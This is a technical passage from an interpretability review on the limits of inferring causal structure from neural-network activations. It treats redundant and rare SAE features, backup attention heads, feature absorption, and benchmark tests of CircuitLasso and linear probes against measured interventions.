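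One simple example is a model with two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats the inputs as unrelated and never uses the curve, but the curve still appears in its activations. A researcher who finds it there could easily mistake it for something the model has learned.

In another example, a layer approximates $x^2$ with ten units, and the next layer uses only the one weighted sum of their activations that gives the approximation. The other nine directions are by-products. The ten activations alone don't show which direction is useful, because that depends on the next layer's weights.

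As a third example, suppose a model processes red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with room for four features would probably learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. It would describe the activations well, but its features would not match the variables the model uses.

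One of the critics' three main replies was that researchers can test a feature by steering with it or removing it. A defender of the argument answered that such a test gives only partial evidence, because intervening on a direction that is merely close to one the model uses will also change the output.

Another reply was that features can be useful even if they divide things up differently from the model. The combined influence of "red square" and "red circle" should equal that of "red", so an analysis in terms of the four shapes need not misrepresent anything. The original authors objected that the same argument would defend raw neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, but researchers gave up on them because they don't make the computation easy to follow.

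The third was that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. The authors accepted that their argument was not decisive. They favoured methods that use information from several layers, but agreed that the existing ones don't fully solve the problem. For example, if a layer only rotates the two inputs on the curve, the curve is present before and after the layer, and a method that uses both layers will still find the curve.

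A feature can be informative without matching the model's own variables, as the critics say. That may be enough for monitoring what a model represents, but it does not help much with measuring causes, because the test the critics recommend for whether a feature matters is an intervention.

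## What do redundant and rare features do to the evidence?

Researchers seldom record everything that determines a feature, so most features keep some variation that the other recorded variables don't explain. The amount of this leftover variation controls how precisely a regression can estimate the feature's effect. When we regress an output $y$ on several features, the estimated coefficient of a feature $x$ has a variance of about

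$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n \cdot \operatorname{Var}(x) \cdot (1 - R^2)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $y$ that the regression leaves unexplained, and $R^2$ is the share of $x$'s variance that a linear regression on the other features explains. The formula comes from three steps:

1. Predict $x$ from the other features and keep the prediction error $\tilde x$. Its variance is $\operatorname{Var}(x)(1 - R^2)$.
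2. The coefficient of $x$ in the full regression equals the slope of $y$ on $\tilde x$ alone.
3. The slope on a single variable has variance $\sigma^2$ divided by $n$ times that variable's variance.

Redundancy pushes $R^2$ towards 1, and rarity pushes $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ towards 0. Either one inflates the error, but only redundancy can make it infinite for a feature that does fire:

| $R^2$ | Data needed for the same precision, relative to $R^2 = 0$ |
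|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 times as much |
| 0.99 | 100 times as much |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 times as much |
| 1 | No amount is enough |

A feature that is 1 on a small share $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest has a variance of about $p$, so $n \cdot \operatorname{Var}(x)$ is roughly the number of times it fires. A feature that fires once per million tokens therefore needs about 250,000 times as much data as one that is on half the time to reach the same precision, which is a large but finite amount. The effects of rarity and redundancy multiply. If a feature fires 1,000 times and has an $R^2$ of 0.99 when regressed on the other features, its coefficient is only as precise as ten independent firings would make it.

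### When the leftover is model error

In most textbook uses of the formula, $\sigma^2$ represents noise, but in a network it comes from unrecorded units and from fitting the wrong kind of function. If every input is recorded and the equation is right, $\sigma^2$ is zero and any $R^2$ below 1 is harmless. Collecting more data may not reduce the error if the equation is wrong.

Suppose that $h_2 = h_1 + 0.1h_1^2$ and that the output is $y = h_1 + 0.05h_1^2$, which ignores $h_2$. If $h_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, it explains 98% of the variance of $h_2$. A linear regression then gives

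$$y = 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2,$$

which fits every run perfectly. The estimated $\sigma^2$ is zero, so the software reports a coefficient of 0.5 on $h_2$ with no uncertainty at all. The true effect of $h_2$ is zero.

The regression can only use the part of $h_2$ that $h_1$ doesn't predict linearly, which here is a slight curve. The output also curves slightly, and the regression attributes that curve to $h_2$. In general, model error $e$ shifts a coefficient by $\operatorname{Cov}(e, \tilde x)/\operatorname{Var}(\tilde x)$. High redundancy makes the denominator small, so even a small model error can shift the coefficient a lot. The table above is a best case for activations, because a hundredfold more data makes up for an $R^2$ of 0.99 only if the fitted equation is close to the true one.

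### Two identical coordinates

Guo and colleagues give the simplest case of complete redundancy, in which two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal and the output depends only on $x_2$. As with the one-to-one chain, any split of the weight between the two fits the recordings. The recordings determine only the sum of the two weights, which is the effect of raising both coordinates together. Treating the pair as one variable therefore loses nothing unless someone later edits only one coordinate.

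Regression software with a penalty on large weights still returns a single answer. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, puts 0.5 on each coordinate. The lasso, which CircuitLasso uses, penalises absolute weights and so scores every split between 0 and 1 equally. Its result therefore depends on details of the algorithm.

The lasso can also select the wrong coordinate. Suppose the output depends only on $x_2$, with a weight of 1, and $x_1$ is always twice $x_2$. A weight of 0.5 on $x_1$ fits equally well and has half the penalty, so the lasso selects $x_1$ at any sample size. Rescaling the two to equal variance makes the penalties equal but still doesn't identify which coordinate the output depends on.

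If the coordinates sometimes differ, all the evidence for separating their effects comes from the runs on which they differ. Suppose each coordinate is 0 or 1 with equal probability and they disagree on 1% of runs. Their correlation is then 0.98, and separating their effects takes about 25 times as much data as it would if they were independent. Someone who can run the model on more text can usually collect that much.

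Checking features in pairs can miss redundancy. If one feature is the sum of 100 independent features of equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, even though the 100 together determine it completely.

### Backup heads

Transformers contain a lot of redundancy, though little of it is exact duplication. The best-studied case involves attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2-small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three "name-mover" heads help write "Mary". The model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as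 the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head can be undetectable while the primary heads are working. They construct a model in which a backup head and an irrelevant head have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed alone. Only the backup matters once the primary heads are removed. Of these three measurements, recordings contain only the activations, so they can't distinguish the two heads either.

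The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup, and real backups are easier to detect. In GPT-2-small, the best score computed from the intact model ranked a backup above another head about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method that first removes the primary heads did so 94% of the time.

A backup head's attention depends on the output of the heads it replaces, so it is not a duplicate of them. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already promoting. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the name more and promote it. Two other heads lower the score of names they attend to. They account for 39% of the repair because they attend less to the right name once the name movers are gone.

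The activations of a primary head and its backup can therefore differ considerably on ordinary text, and $R^2$ need not be high. The recordings are inadequate because they include no runs in which the primary heads are off and everything else is normal. Prompts on which the name movers happen to be weak might provide some evidence, but whatever weakens them probably affects the backups too.

Self-repair is common but partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B, using the 2% of a million training-data tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in its later layers, but the output usually still changed by a small, noticeable amount. Other model sizes and families showed the same pattern.

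Some of this repair comes from normalisation rather than from a second component. Removing a head changes the scale factor that a normalisation layer applies, which strengthens or weakens the outputs of the remaining components. Counting self-repaired heads therefore overstates how many have a backup.

### Copies, splits and absorbed features

SAE features come closer to exact redundancy. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared the features of adjacent layers in GPT-2-small over 10 million tokens. More than half of the features at each layer had no close match in a neighbouring layer, but many of the rest had a near copy, with a correlation of at least 0.95. One feature for panic and anxiety continued through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between consecutive layers.

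If a graph includes both copies as possible causes of a later feature, a correlation of 0.95 between them raises the amount of data needed to separate their effects about tenfold, and a correlation of 0.99 raises it about fiftyfold. More text can supply that data, but the differences between the copies may not reflect anything in the network. Each layer has its own SAE, and two SAEs can encode the same direction slightly differently, so a regression might be separating the copies by differences between their encoders.

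**Splitting** occurs when a wide SAE replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) models it by dividing the inputs into non-overlapping groups and giving each group its own feature, so no two narrow features ever fire together.

Real splits are less tidy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from GPT-2-small in which at least ten features share a single yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence. Those features fire on small and *mostly* disjoint sets of prompts.

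$R^2$ doesn't reveal that a feature has been split, because two features that each fire on one token in 10,000 and never together have a correlation of only about −0.0001. Splitting instead reduces $\operatorname{Var}(x)$. If a feature is split into ten equal parts, each part is a tenth as common, so estimating its effect takes ten times as much text. If a researcher combines features from a narrow SAE and a wide one, the general feature may equal the sum of its parts, in which case $R^2$ is exactly 1.

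A feature split may not correspond to anything the network does. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Makelov and co-authors on data with only two true features. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features scored better on the SAE training objective than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties. The training objective can therefore favor splitting features even with unlimited data.

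**Absorption** occurs when a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one fires. Take a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short":

| Word | True features (starts with S, "short") | SAE features after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't start with S | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Starts with S, but isn't "short" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The SAE still reconstructs the activations perfectly, because its "short" feature now includes the direction for S. It also uses one active feature for "short" instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this in a small SAE that has one feature for each of four true ones. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one fired only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

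Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. Let $p_0$, $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ be the probabilities of the three rows. Because every "short" starts with S, the true features have a positive covariance, $p_0 p_{11}$. The SAE features have a negative covariance, $-p_{10} p_{11}$. A causal discovery method would therefore receive data in which "starts with S" is less likely when "short" is active.

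Shi and colleagues discuss an example of this in a trained model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words starting with S identified them fairly well (an $F_1$ score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but did not activate on "short". Removing the feature for "short" lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5.

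An arrow from "short" to the letter S would correctly predict the effect of that edit, but it would suggest that the model has a special rule for spelling "short", when the feature contains the general information about S.

Average absorption rates in the same line of work reached about 0.35. This figure depends on hand-set thresholds and covers only first-letter spelling, so it may not hold for other concepts. Absorption rates rose with wider and sparser SAEs, but an SAE with too few features tends to merge correlated ones.

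### A circuit with a known wiring diagram

*Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* (Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder, 2011) describes a similar problem in the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach and whose connections were already known. Three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire in that order and then repeat.

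Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. Its value is the logarithm of a ratio, the prediction error without the extra signal divided by the error with it. In recordings from four crabs, the method correctly detected the effects of neuron PD on LP and of LP on PY. It also detected an effect of PY on PD in all four, although PY has no synapse onto PD. The method used only the previous 400 milliseconds of activity, which is too short for the indirect route through LP to explain this result.

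Kispersky and colleagues attribute the false link between PY and PD to the circuit's regular rhythm, in which PY always fires shortly before PD. When they simulated neurons with the same wiring but irregular firing, the false link disappeared, though the method narrowly missed one of the five real connections. In 84 simulated circuits with rhythmic firing, the value for the false link averaged 0.22 when the rhythm was fully normal and 0.15 when it was not. The values for the real synapses were almost unrelated to the synapses' strength.

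In *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) argue more broadly that Granger causality fails because of the mechanisms that keep a circuit working when parts of it break. They expect the problem to be worse in vertebrate brains, which have many redundant neurons.

That goes further than the experiments, which varied how regular the rhythm was but not how robust the circuit was. Still, the two are related in this circuit. PD keeps bursting whatever LP does, so LP's real effect on PD shows up only as small shifts in timing.

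The redundancy in this circuit is also only approximate. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* introduces a method that uses exact firing times instead of time bins. Given 20,000 events per target neuron, it recovered the connections in nine simulations of the circuit with two errors, both missed links. A standard method with time bins inferred the false PY–PD link every time.

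The crab recordings lasted 3 to 10 seconds, with a cycle of about one second, so the original study had much less data. The simulations also had large noise and no hidden neurons. Noise occasionally breaks the rhythm, which lets a good method tell the signals apart, but a network's forward pass has no noise.

### How often SAE features fire

Most SAE features are rare by design. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) studied an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. About 107 of them are active on a typical token, so the average feature fires on roughly one token in 10,000.

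Firing rates vary widely around the average. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that they approximately follow a Zipf curve ($R^2$ = 0.982), the pattern in which a few words make up much of ordinary text while most words are rare. Most features therefore fire less often than the average.

Tian and colleagues required at least 15 example texts for each feature from a sample of 2 million tokens, or about 7.5 per million tokens. They also dropped features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their examples. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed both tests. They excluded 79% of features at a width of one million and 51% at 65,000, so a larger share of features is hard to study in wider SAEs. These figures combine both tests, so they don't show how many features were excluded for being rare.

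*Llama Scope* (2024) reports firing rates for SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers considered a model satisfactory if about 10% of its features never fired in 100,000 tokens, and they tried to keep the share of features that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2%. Wider SAEs again had lower firing rates, because the number of active features per token stayed at 50.

Small samples can make a rare feature look dead. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) defines a dead feature as one that fires on fewer than one token in ten million, and it measured rates on about 10.2 million tokens. A feature that fires at exactly one token in ten million has about a 36% chance of never appearing in that sample.

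Averages are also misleading when a feature rarely fires. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on 1% of prompts, and the output responds to it with a slope of 2 on those prompts and 0 elsewhere. Removing the feature lowers the output by 0.02 on average. Multiplying the average activation by the average slope gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is a hundred times too small. The difference is the covariance between the feature's activation and the output's sensitivity to it. Guo and colleagues show that this covariance can outweigh the product of the averages when a feature seldom fires.

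### Rare combinations and impossible ones

A billion tokens is a realistic sample for a well-funded project. It contains plenty of firings for most features but few coincidences between rare ones. The table assumes that two features fire independently and at the same rate:

| Rate of each feature | Firings of each in a billion tokens | Expected coincidences in a billion tokens | Tokens needed for 1,000 coincidences |
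|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 trillion |

A thousand firings are enough to estimate the effect of one feature with a standard error of about 3% of $\sigma$. They are also enough for two features whose effects add. But if the next unit fires only when both features do, as $H$ did in the coin example, the evidence comes from tokens where both fire. Two features that each fire once per million tokens are expected to fire together once per trillion.

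Related features activate together more often than independent ones because the same texts tend to activate them. Even so, Balcells and colleagues generally had few joint activations, and they warn that a correlation based on fewer than about ten might be spurious. Billions of tokens would have helped but would have taken too long to process. Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million barely changed their similarity scores.

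Other combinations can't occur at all. In the ideal models of splitting and absorption, two parts of a split feature never fire together, and neither do an absorbed feature and the one that absorbed it. Two identical coordinates never take different values. In the small network at the start, $H_1$ is never 2 while $H_2$ is 0. Positivity fails for such combinations, so their effects are unidentifiable.

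Counting how often two features fire on the same token can sometimes distinguish rare combinations from impossible ones. If each feature fires once in 10,000 tokens and they are independent, we'd expect them to fire together ten times in a billion tokens, with about one chance in 22,000 that they never do. Finding no such tokens would therefore be strong evidence that something keeps them from firing together. If each feature fires only once per million tokens, we'd expect to find none even if they were independent, so finding none would not be evidence either way.

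Even when a combination of feature values is convincingly absent, the data don't show why. The network may make the combination impossible, or the sampled texts may just not produce it. Someone with the weights could in principle prove that no input produces it. For the small network this takes one line of algebra, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

Near-impossible combinations are more useful than impossible ones. Balcells and colleagues found a feature for Estonia that almost never fired without two features in the previous layer, one for the Baltic region and one for names of places, especially in Estonia. Each of these was active in at least 99.9% of the cases in which the Estonia feature fired. The few exceptions could show whether the Estonia feature needs both.

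### Choosing and reweighting inputs

Researchers can depart from the natural distribution of text by reweighting the runs they already have, searching for texts that activate a feature, or writing new ones.

Reweighting adds no information. If a feature fires 1,000 times in a billion tokens, counting each firing a million times still leaves only 1,000 observed firings. Reweighting also can't create missing combinations, because they have no samples to weight.

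Taking a subset can save a lot of computing time, though. Comparing a single feature's 1,000 firings with 1,000 other tokens gives a standard error only about 1.4 times as large as using the full billion tokens would. Reweighting is also a useful check on the fitted equation, because the coefficients should stay about the same under different weights if the equation is right and will often change if it is wrong.

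Choosing inputs can make rare features common in the sample, but a careless choice creates new problems. If a researcher comparing two rare features collects only texts on which one or the other fires, almost every text will have exactly one of them active. Each feature then predicts the other almost perfectly ($R^2$ near 1), so the two are redundant. Adding texts on which neither fires, so that each of the three groups is a third of the sample, lowers $R^2$ to 0.25. The researcher then needs only a third more data than if the features were uncorrelated. Choosing texts by whether a later unit fired is also risky, because it can make that unit's independent causes look dependent.

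*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trained a language model to write texts that activate a chosen feature, and tested it on 512 features of a 131,000-feature SAE for Qwen3.6-27B. For the three more common quarters of these features, the best of eight texts activated the feature 97% to 98% of the time. For the rarest quarter, the rate was 62%, and using the best of 64 texts raised it only to 76%. With a second SAE of two million features, the best of eight texts activated the feature 79% of the time for the most common quarter of the tested features and 18% of the time for the least common quarter.

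When a feature fires only once per million tokens, generating texts to activate it requires far less text than searching a corpus, even if only a modest share of them succeed. But the generated texts may differ from natural ones. For the rarest quarter of features in the smaller SAE, the best of eight generated texts typically reached only 23% of the feature's highest activation in a 10-million-token corpus. A researcher who mixed the two kinds of text would have to assume that weak, artificial firings have the same effects as strong, natural ones.

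The experiment targeted one feature at a time. Finding text that activates two unrelated features together is harder, but in principle it needn't take a trillion tokens to produce a pair that would coincide once in a trillion. If the features respond to different topics, a single sentence about both might be enough. Designing pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect takes this idea further.

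Choosing the inputs helps most with near-redundant features. If two features disagree on 1% of natural runs, a researcher can build a sample in which they disagree half the time, which brings their correlation close to zero. Unusual text may also separate features that never disagree in an ordinary corpus, because the corpus covers only a small part of what the network can process. But if two coordinates are equal on every possible input, no choice of text will separate them.

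## How well have observational methods done where the truth could be checked?

For most of the causal graphs fitted to activations, researchers had no known answer to check against. In an early example, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, built causal models of image classifiers. They compressed the activations at several depths into small feature maps, reduced each map to "high" or "low", and estimated how each layer's maps depended on those of the layer before. They assumed the structure, drawing an arrow from every map to every map in the next layer. Their data were partly interventional, since they set each map to zero at random with probability 0.1. In a pedestrian detector, they estimated an average effect on the output of 0.097 for a map that traced people's outlines and 0.0007 for a map that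 responded to feet. These numbers are plausible, but Harradon and colleagues had no independent measurement to compare them with.

Three other studies did have something to check their results against. One used transformers with known circuits, one measured the effects of editing real language models, and one examined a computer chip whose design engineers already understand.

### CircuitLasso on networks with known circuits

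Yin and colleagues published CircuitLasso in June 2026 and tested it on InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. They used the 16 main synthetic networks and one that performs the Mary-and-John task from the previous section. The variables were the outputs of attention and feedforward blocks, and the procedure had four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of normal prompts and an equal number of "corrupted" ones, which change a detail that matters to the task, and pool the recordings.
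2. Average each activation over all the tokens in a prompt.
3. Regress the activations of each block on those of every earlier block, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
4. Infer the circuit's edges from the weights that survive.

Yin and colleagues describe the residuals of their regression as linearization error instead of noise, because activations are deterministic. The size of this error depends on the prompts, since the best linear approximation can differ from one set of prompts to another. For the unit $\max(0, x)$, the best line has a slope of 1 if every input is positive and 0 if every input is negative, so the same connection can look strong or absent depending on the prompts.

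Each graph's score was its structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that must be added, removed or reversed to turn it into the true graph. In the coin example, PC returned three of the four true edges and no false ones, so its distance was 1. A graph with no edges would have had a distance of 4.

The comparison methods were two versions of attribution patching. Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a connection carried its value from the corrupted prompt instead of the normal one. EAP-ig averages gradients at several points between the two values, which makes the estimate less sensitive to curvature. The average distance over all 17 networks was 3.16 for CircuitLasso, 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso was the fastest, taking 16 seconds per network, compared with 49 for EAP-ig and 34 for EAP.

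Yin and colleagues conclude that their method matches the accuracy of the best intervention-based methods at a fraction of the cost. That's fair as far as it goes, but a distance of about 3 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the circuits are. The 16 synthetic networks have only 53 true edges between them, and nine of the networks have just two each. An empty graph misses every true edge and draws no false ones, so its average distance would be 53/16, or about 3.3. The table compares it with the three methods on the same 16 networks:

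| Method | Missed edges per network | False edges per network | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.35 |
| EAP-ig | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 |

CircuitLasso improves on the empty graph by about one edge per network. It did better than the empty graph on 11 networks, equally well on two and worse on three. In total, it found about 23 of the 53 true edges and drew seven false ones, all in two networks. On the worst network, it found two of the eight true edges and drew five false ones.

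Missed edges made up 81% of its errors. Yin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because false edges usually cause more trouble in practice. That may be right, but the distance also favours cautious methods when the true graph has so few edges.

CircuitLasso's average distance rises from 2.35 on the synthetic networks to 3.16 on all 17 because of the Mary-and-John network. The averages imply a distance of about 16 on that network for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for EAP. EAP therefore did best on the most realistic task, despite doing worst on the synthetic networks.

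We can learn little about determinism from these results. CircuitLasso runs no independence tests, and regression can work without noise, as an earlier section explained. EAP-ig uses gradients, which exist whether or not a unit has noise, yet it missed nearly as many edges as CircuitLasso. No method found both edges in any of the nine networks with two true edges. Most of the misses probably have some other cause, such as connections too weak for any of the methods to detect. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso took 3.7 times as long and only lowered the average distance over all 17 networks to 2.84, so nonlinearity doesn't seem to be the main problem either.

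The design also made the task easier than discovering a graph from ordinary recordings, because CircuitLasso took the order of the layers as given and so could not draw an arrow backwards. The fixed order also rules out one kind of false success. Yin and colleagues cite Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, who showed in 2021 that similar regression methods can do well on synthetic benchmarks just by sorting variables by their variance. CircuitLasso cannot benefit from such sorting, but the benchmark tests only whether it can tell which of the permitted edges are real.

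The second advantage came from the corrupted prompts, which Yin and colleagues included to make the comparison fair, because EAP and EAP-ig need them. These prompts vary the information that the circuit processes while leaving much of the rest unchanged. The relevant units therefore show more varied combinations of values than they would in ordinary text, which reduces the positivity problem. CircuitLasso did not intervene on activations, but its data came from a designed experiment on the inputs. The method might do worse with only activations recorded on ordinary text.

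### The same method on 32,768 features per layer

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2, where nobody knows the true graph. They used 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics publications. Each of the 12 layers has 32,768 features, so with 8,551 sentences there are at least 24,217 independent ways to change the weights in the regression for a single feature without changing the fit. The choice of weights therefore depends on the sparsity penalty.

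Some of the resulting links look sensible, such as a chain of features for words ending in "-self" that runs from layer 8 to layer 12. But Yin and colleagues also report a link from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. They call it spurious and suggest that it arose because the two concepts often occur in the same sentence, as in their example "He said that himself was hungry."

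GPT-2's architecture supports their judgement. The model passes information only from earlier words to later ones, and "himself" comes before "hungry" in that sentence. A feature that fires on "hungry" therefore can't affect one that fires on "himself". The regression could not account for word order because it used each feature's average over the whole sentence. Averaging over tokens is enough to produce an error like this, even in a network with plenty of noise.

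They were also suspicious of a link from a layer 8 feature for eating to a layer 9 feature for hunger, since people usually get hungry before they eat. This seems like a weaker reason for doubt, because the order of events in the world doesn't limit the order in which a network computes its features. A word like "meal" could well help a model detect that a sentence is about hunger. Intervening on the eating feature would settle whether the link is causal.

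The last arrows in the graph run from GPT-2's final features to whether a sentence is grammatical. These are harder to interpret causally because the target was the dataset's label, not something GPT-2 computes. The weights therefore show how to predict a linguist's judgement from the features, not how GPT-2 uses them. The predictions also weren't very good. The best regression classified 72.8% of test sentences correctly, and one with a much heavier penalty, whose weights added up to 0.5 instead of about 9,258, still classified 69.1% correctly.

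Yin and colleagues tested the circuit by removing features from GPT-2, and it performed about as well as one that an intervention-based method had found. That is decent evidence that their method picks out features that matter for the prediction, but not evidence for the individual arrows, which they tested by deleting weights from their own regression instead of changing anything in GPT-2.

They also used the method to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They fitted a sparse linear classifier to the SAE features, identified the gender-related features by hand, and set them to zero. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, this gave 90.5% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 61.9% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same biased data. The result is useful, but it doesn't test the method's causal claims about the network,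 because the edited features fed straight into the linear classifier, where the effect of zeroing a feature follows directly from its weight.

### Predicted and measured effects in four language models

In an October 2026 study, Guo and colleagues compared the predictions of a simpler observational method with the results of actual interventions. They ran GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and adding two-digit numbers.

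The observational method was a linear probe. For each feature, the researchers regressed the log-probability of the right answer on how far the final token's activation extended along the feature's direction. They then predicted an edit's effect by multiplying the slope by the size of the edit. They compared this prediction with one from the model's gradient and with the effect they measured when they made the edit.

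They fitted the probes within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise the probes would mostly have picked up differences between answers. Those differences typically accounted for 63% to 82% of a coefficient fitted to all of a task's prompts together.

| Model | Feature–task pairs | Median effect as a share of the probe coefficient | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
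|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The third column compares the gradient-based effect of a small push along the feature with the effect the probe predicts. The last two columns are about removing a single feature, and they include only cases where removing it had some effect.

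The probes were also badly wrong about the features with the largest coefficients. Guo and colleagues took the top ten for each task and pushed each one by a quarter of its standard deviation. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient was closer to the measured effect in all 380 cases, which is unsurprising because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small push.

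Larger pushes are a harder test for the gradient. When the push was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient still had the right sign at least 93% of the time. At five times that size, the gradient was off by more than half its own value in 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and how the features were chosen. It was still nearly always closer to the true effect than the probe was.

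The probe's sign scores of 17% to 35% are below chance largely because of how the test worked. The probe read only the final token, where many features never fire. For those features it predicted that removal would change nothing, which the researchers counted as a wrong sign. They also fitted probes to each feature's direction averaged over the whole prompt, and these probes nearly always gave a non-zero prediction. The signs of these predictions matched that of the gradient-based effect about 60% of the time for GPT-2, 51% and 46% for the two Gemma models, and 84% for Llama. The averaged probes were therefore about as accurate as guessing on the Gemma models.

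### Where the probe's error comes from

Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three parts. Let $\rho$ be the change that the probe predicts and $\alpha$ the gradient-based effect, averaged over prompts. Let $u$ be the average edit and $\gamma$ the average gradient. Finally, let $v$ be the change in the whole activation vector that usually accompanies a change in the feature as large as the one the edit makes. Then

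$$\rho - \alpha = (\rho - v^\top\gamma) + (v - u)^\top\gamma - (\alpha - u^\top\gamma).$$

The equation holds because everything except $\rho$ and $\alpha$ cancels. Its use is that each bracket corresponds to a different mistake:

- **The Stein residual**, $\rho - v^\top\gamma$, comes from fitting a straight line to a curved function. Suppose $x$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $y = x^3$. A line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve's own slope is 3 at both of them.
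- **The omitted-variable term**, $(v - u)^\top\gamma$, arises because a feature usually changes along with many other things, whereas an edit changes only the feature. The two identical coordinates from the previous section are an extreme case.
- **The edit-gradient covariance**, $\alpha - u^\top\gamma$, arises when an edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, $y = x^2/4$, and the edit sets $x$ to 0. The average edit is −1 and the average slope is 1/2, which gives −1/2. But the whole edit happens at $x = 2$, where the slope is 1, so the gradient-based effect is −1.

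The theorem measures how far the probe is from the gradient-based effect, which can differ from how far it is from the true effect. In the last example, setting $x$ to 0 lowers $y$ from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so the true average effect is −1/2. The probe predicts exactly that, while the gradient-based estimate is twice the true effect. The measured interventions are therefore stronger evidence against the probes than the theorem is.

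For small pushes, the third part, the covariance, is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt. The Stein residual was typically 58% to 92% of the size of the probe coefficient, and the omitted-variable term was typically 41% to 59%. When the researchers removed features instead, the covariance made up only 2% to 11% of the combined size of the parts. Rare firing also made the probes less accurate in another way, because many features never fired at the final token, the only one the probe read. Errors at the other tokens count towards the omitted-variable term. When the researchers set features to zero, these errors were the largest part for GPT-2 and both Gemma models, at 37% to 45% of the combined size. For 29% to 37% of the pairs in those models, the probe predicted little or no effect even though the gradient-based effect was not negligible.

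The omitted-variable term is the part most closely related to positivity. It is zero when a feature varies independently of everything else that affects the output, but Guo and colleagues found that features seldom do. They estimated how much redundancy inflates the variance of a feature's coefficient in a regression that controls for the other recorded directions. The median inflation factor was between 78 and 142, depending on the model, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.99 in the previous section's formula. They expect the true factor to be about this large or larger.

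These probes did not try to hold other variables fixed, as a better regression would, so they do not represent observational methods in general well. Guo and colleagues did add the feature's values at other tokens to the regression, and the coefficient changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, although the effect it was supposed to predict stayed the same. Controlling for thousands of other features would have required far more prompts than they had.

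### Small groups and noisy coefficients

Each group had at most eleven prompts, and over 99.9% of a typical push lay outside the directions in which its group's prompts varied. Such small groups made a figure like this almost inevitable. Eleven prompts can span only ten directions, so even a random push among GPT-2's 768 coordinates would have over 99% of its length outside them.

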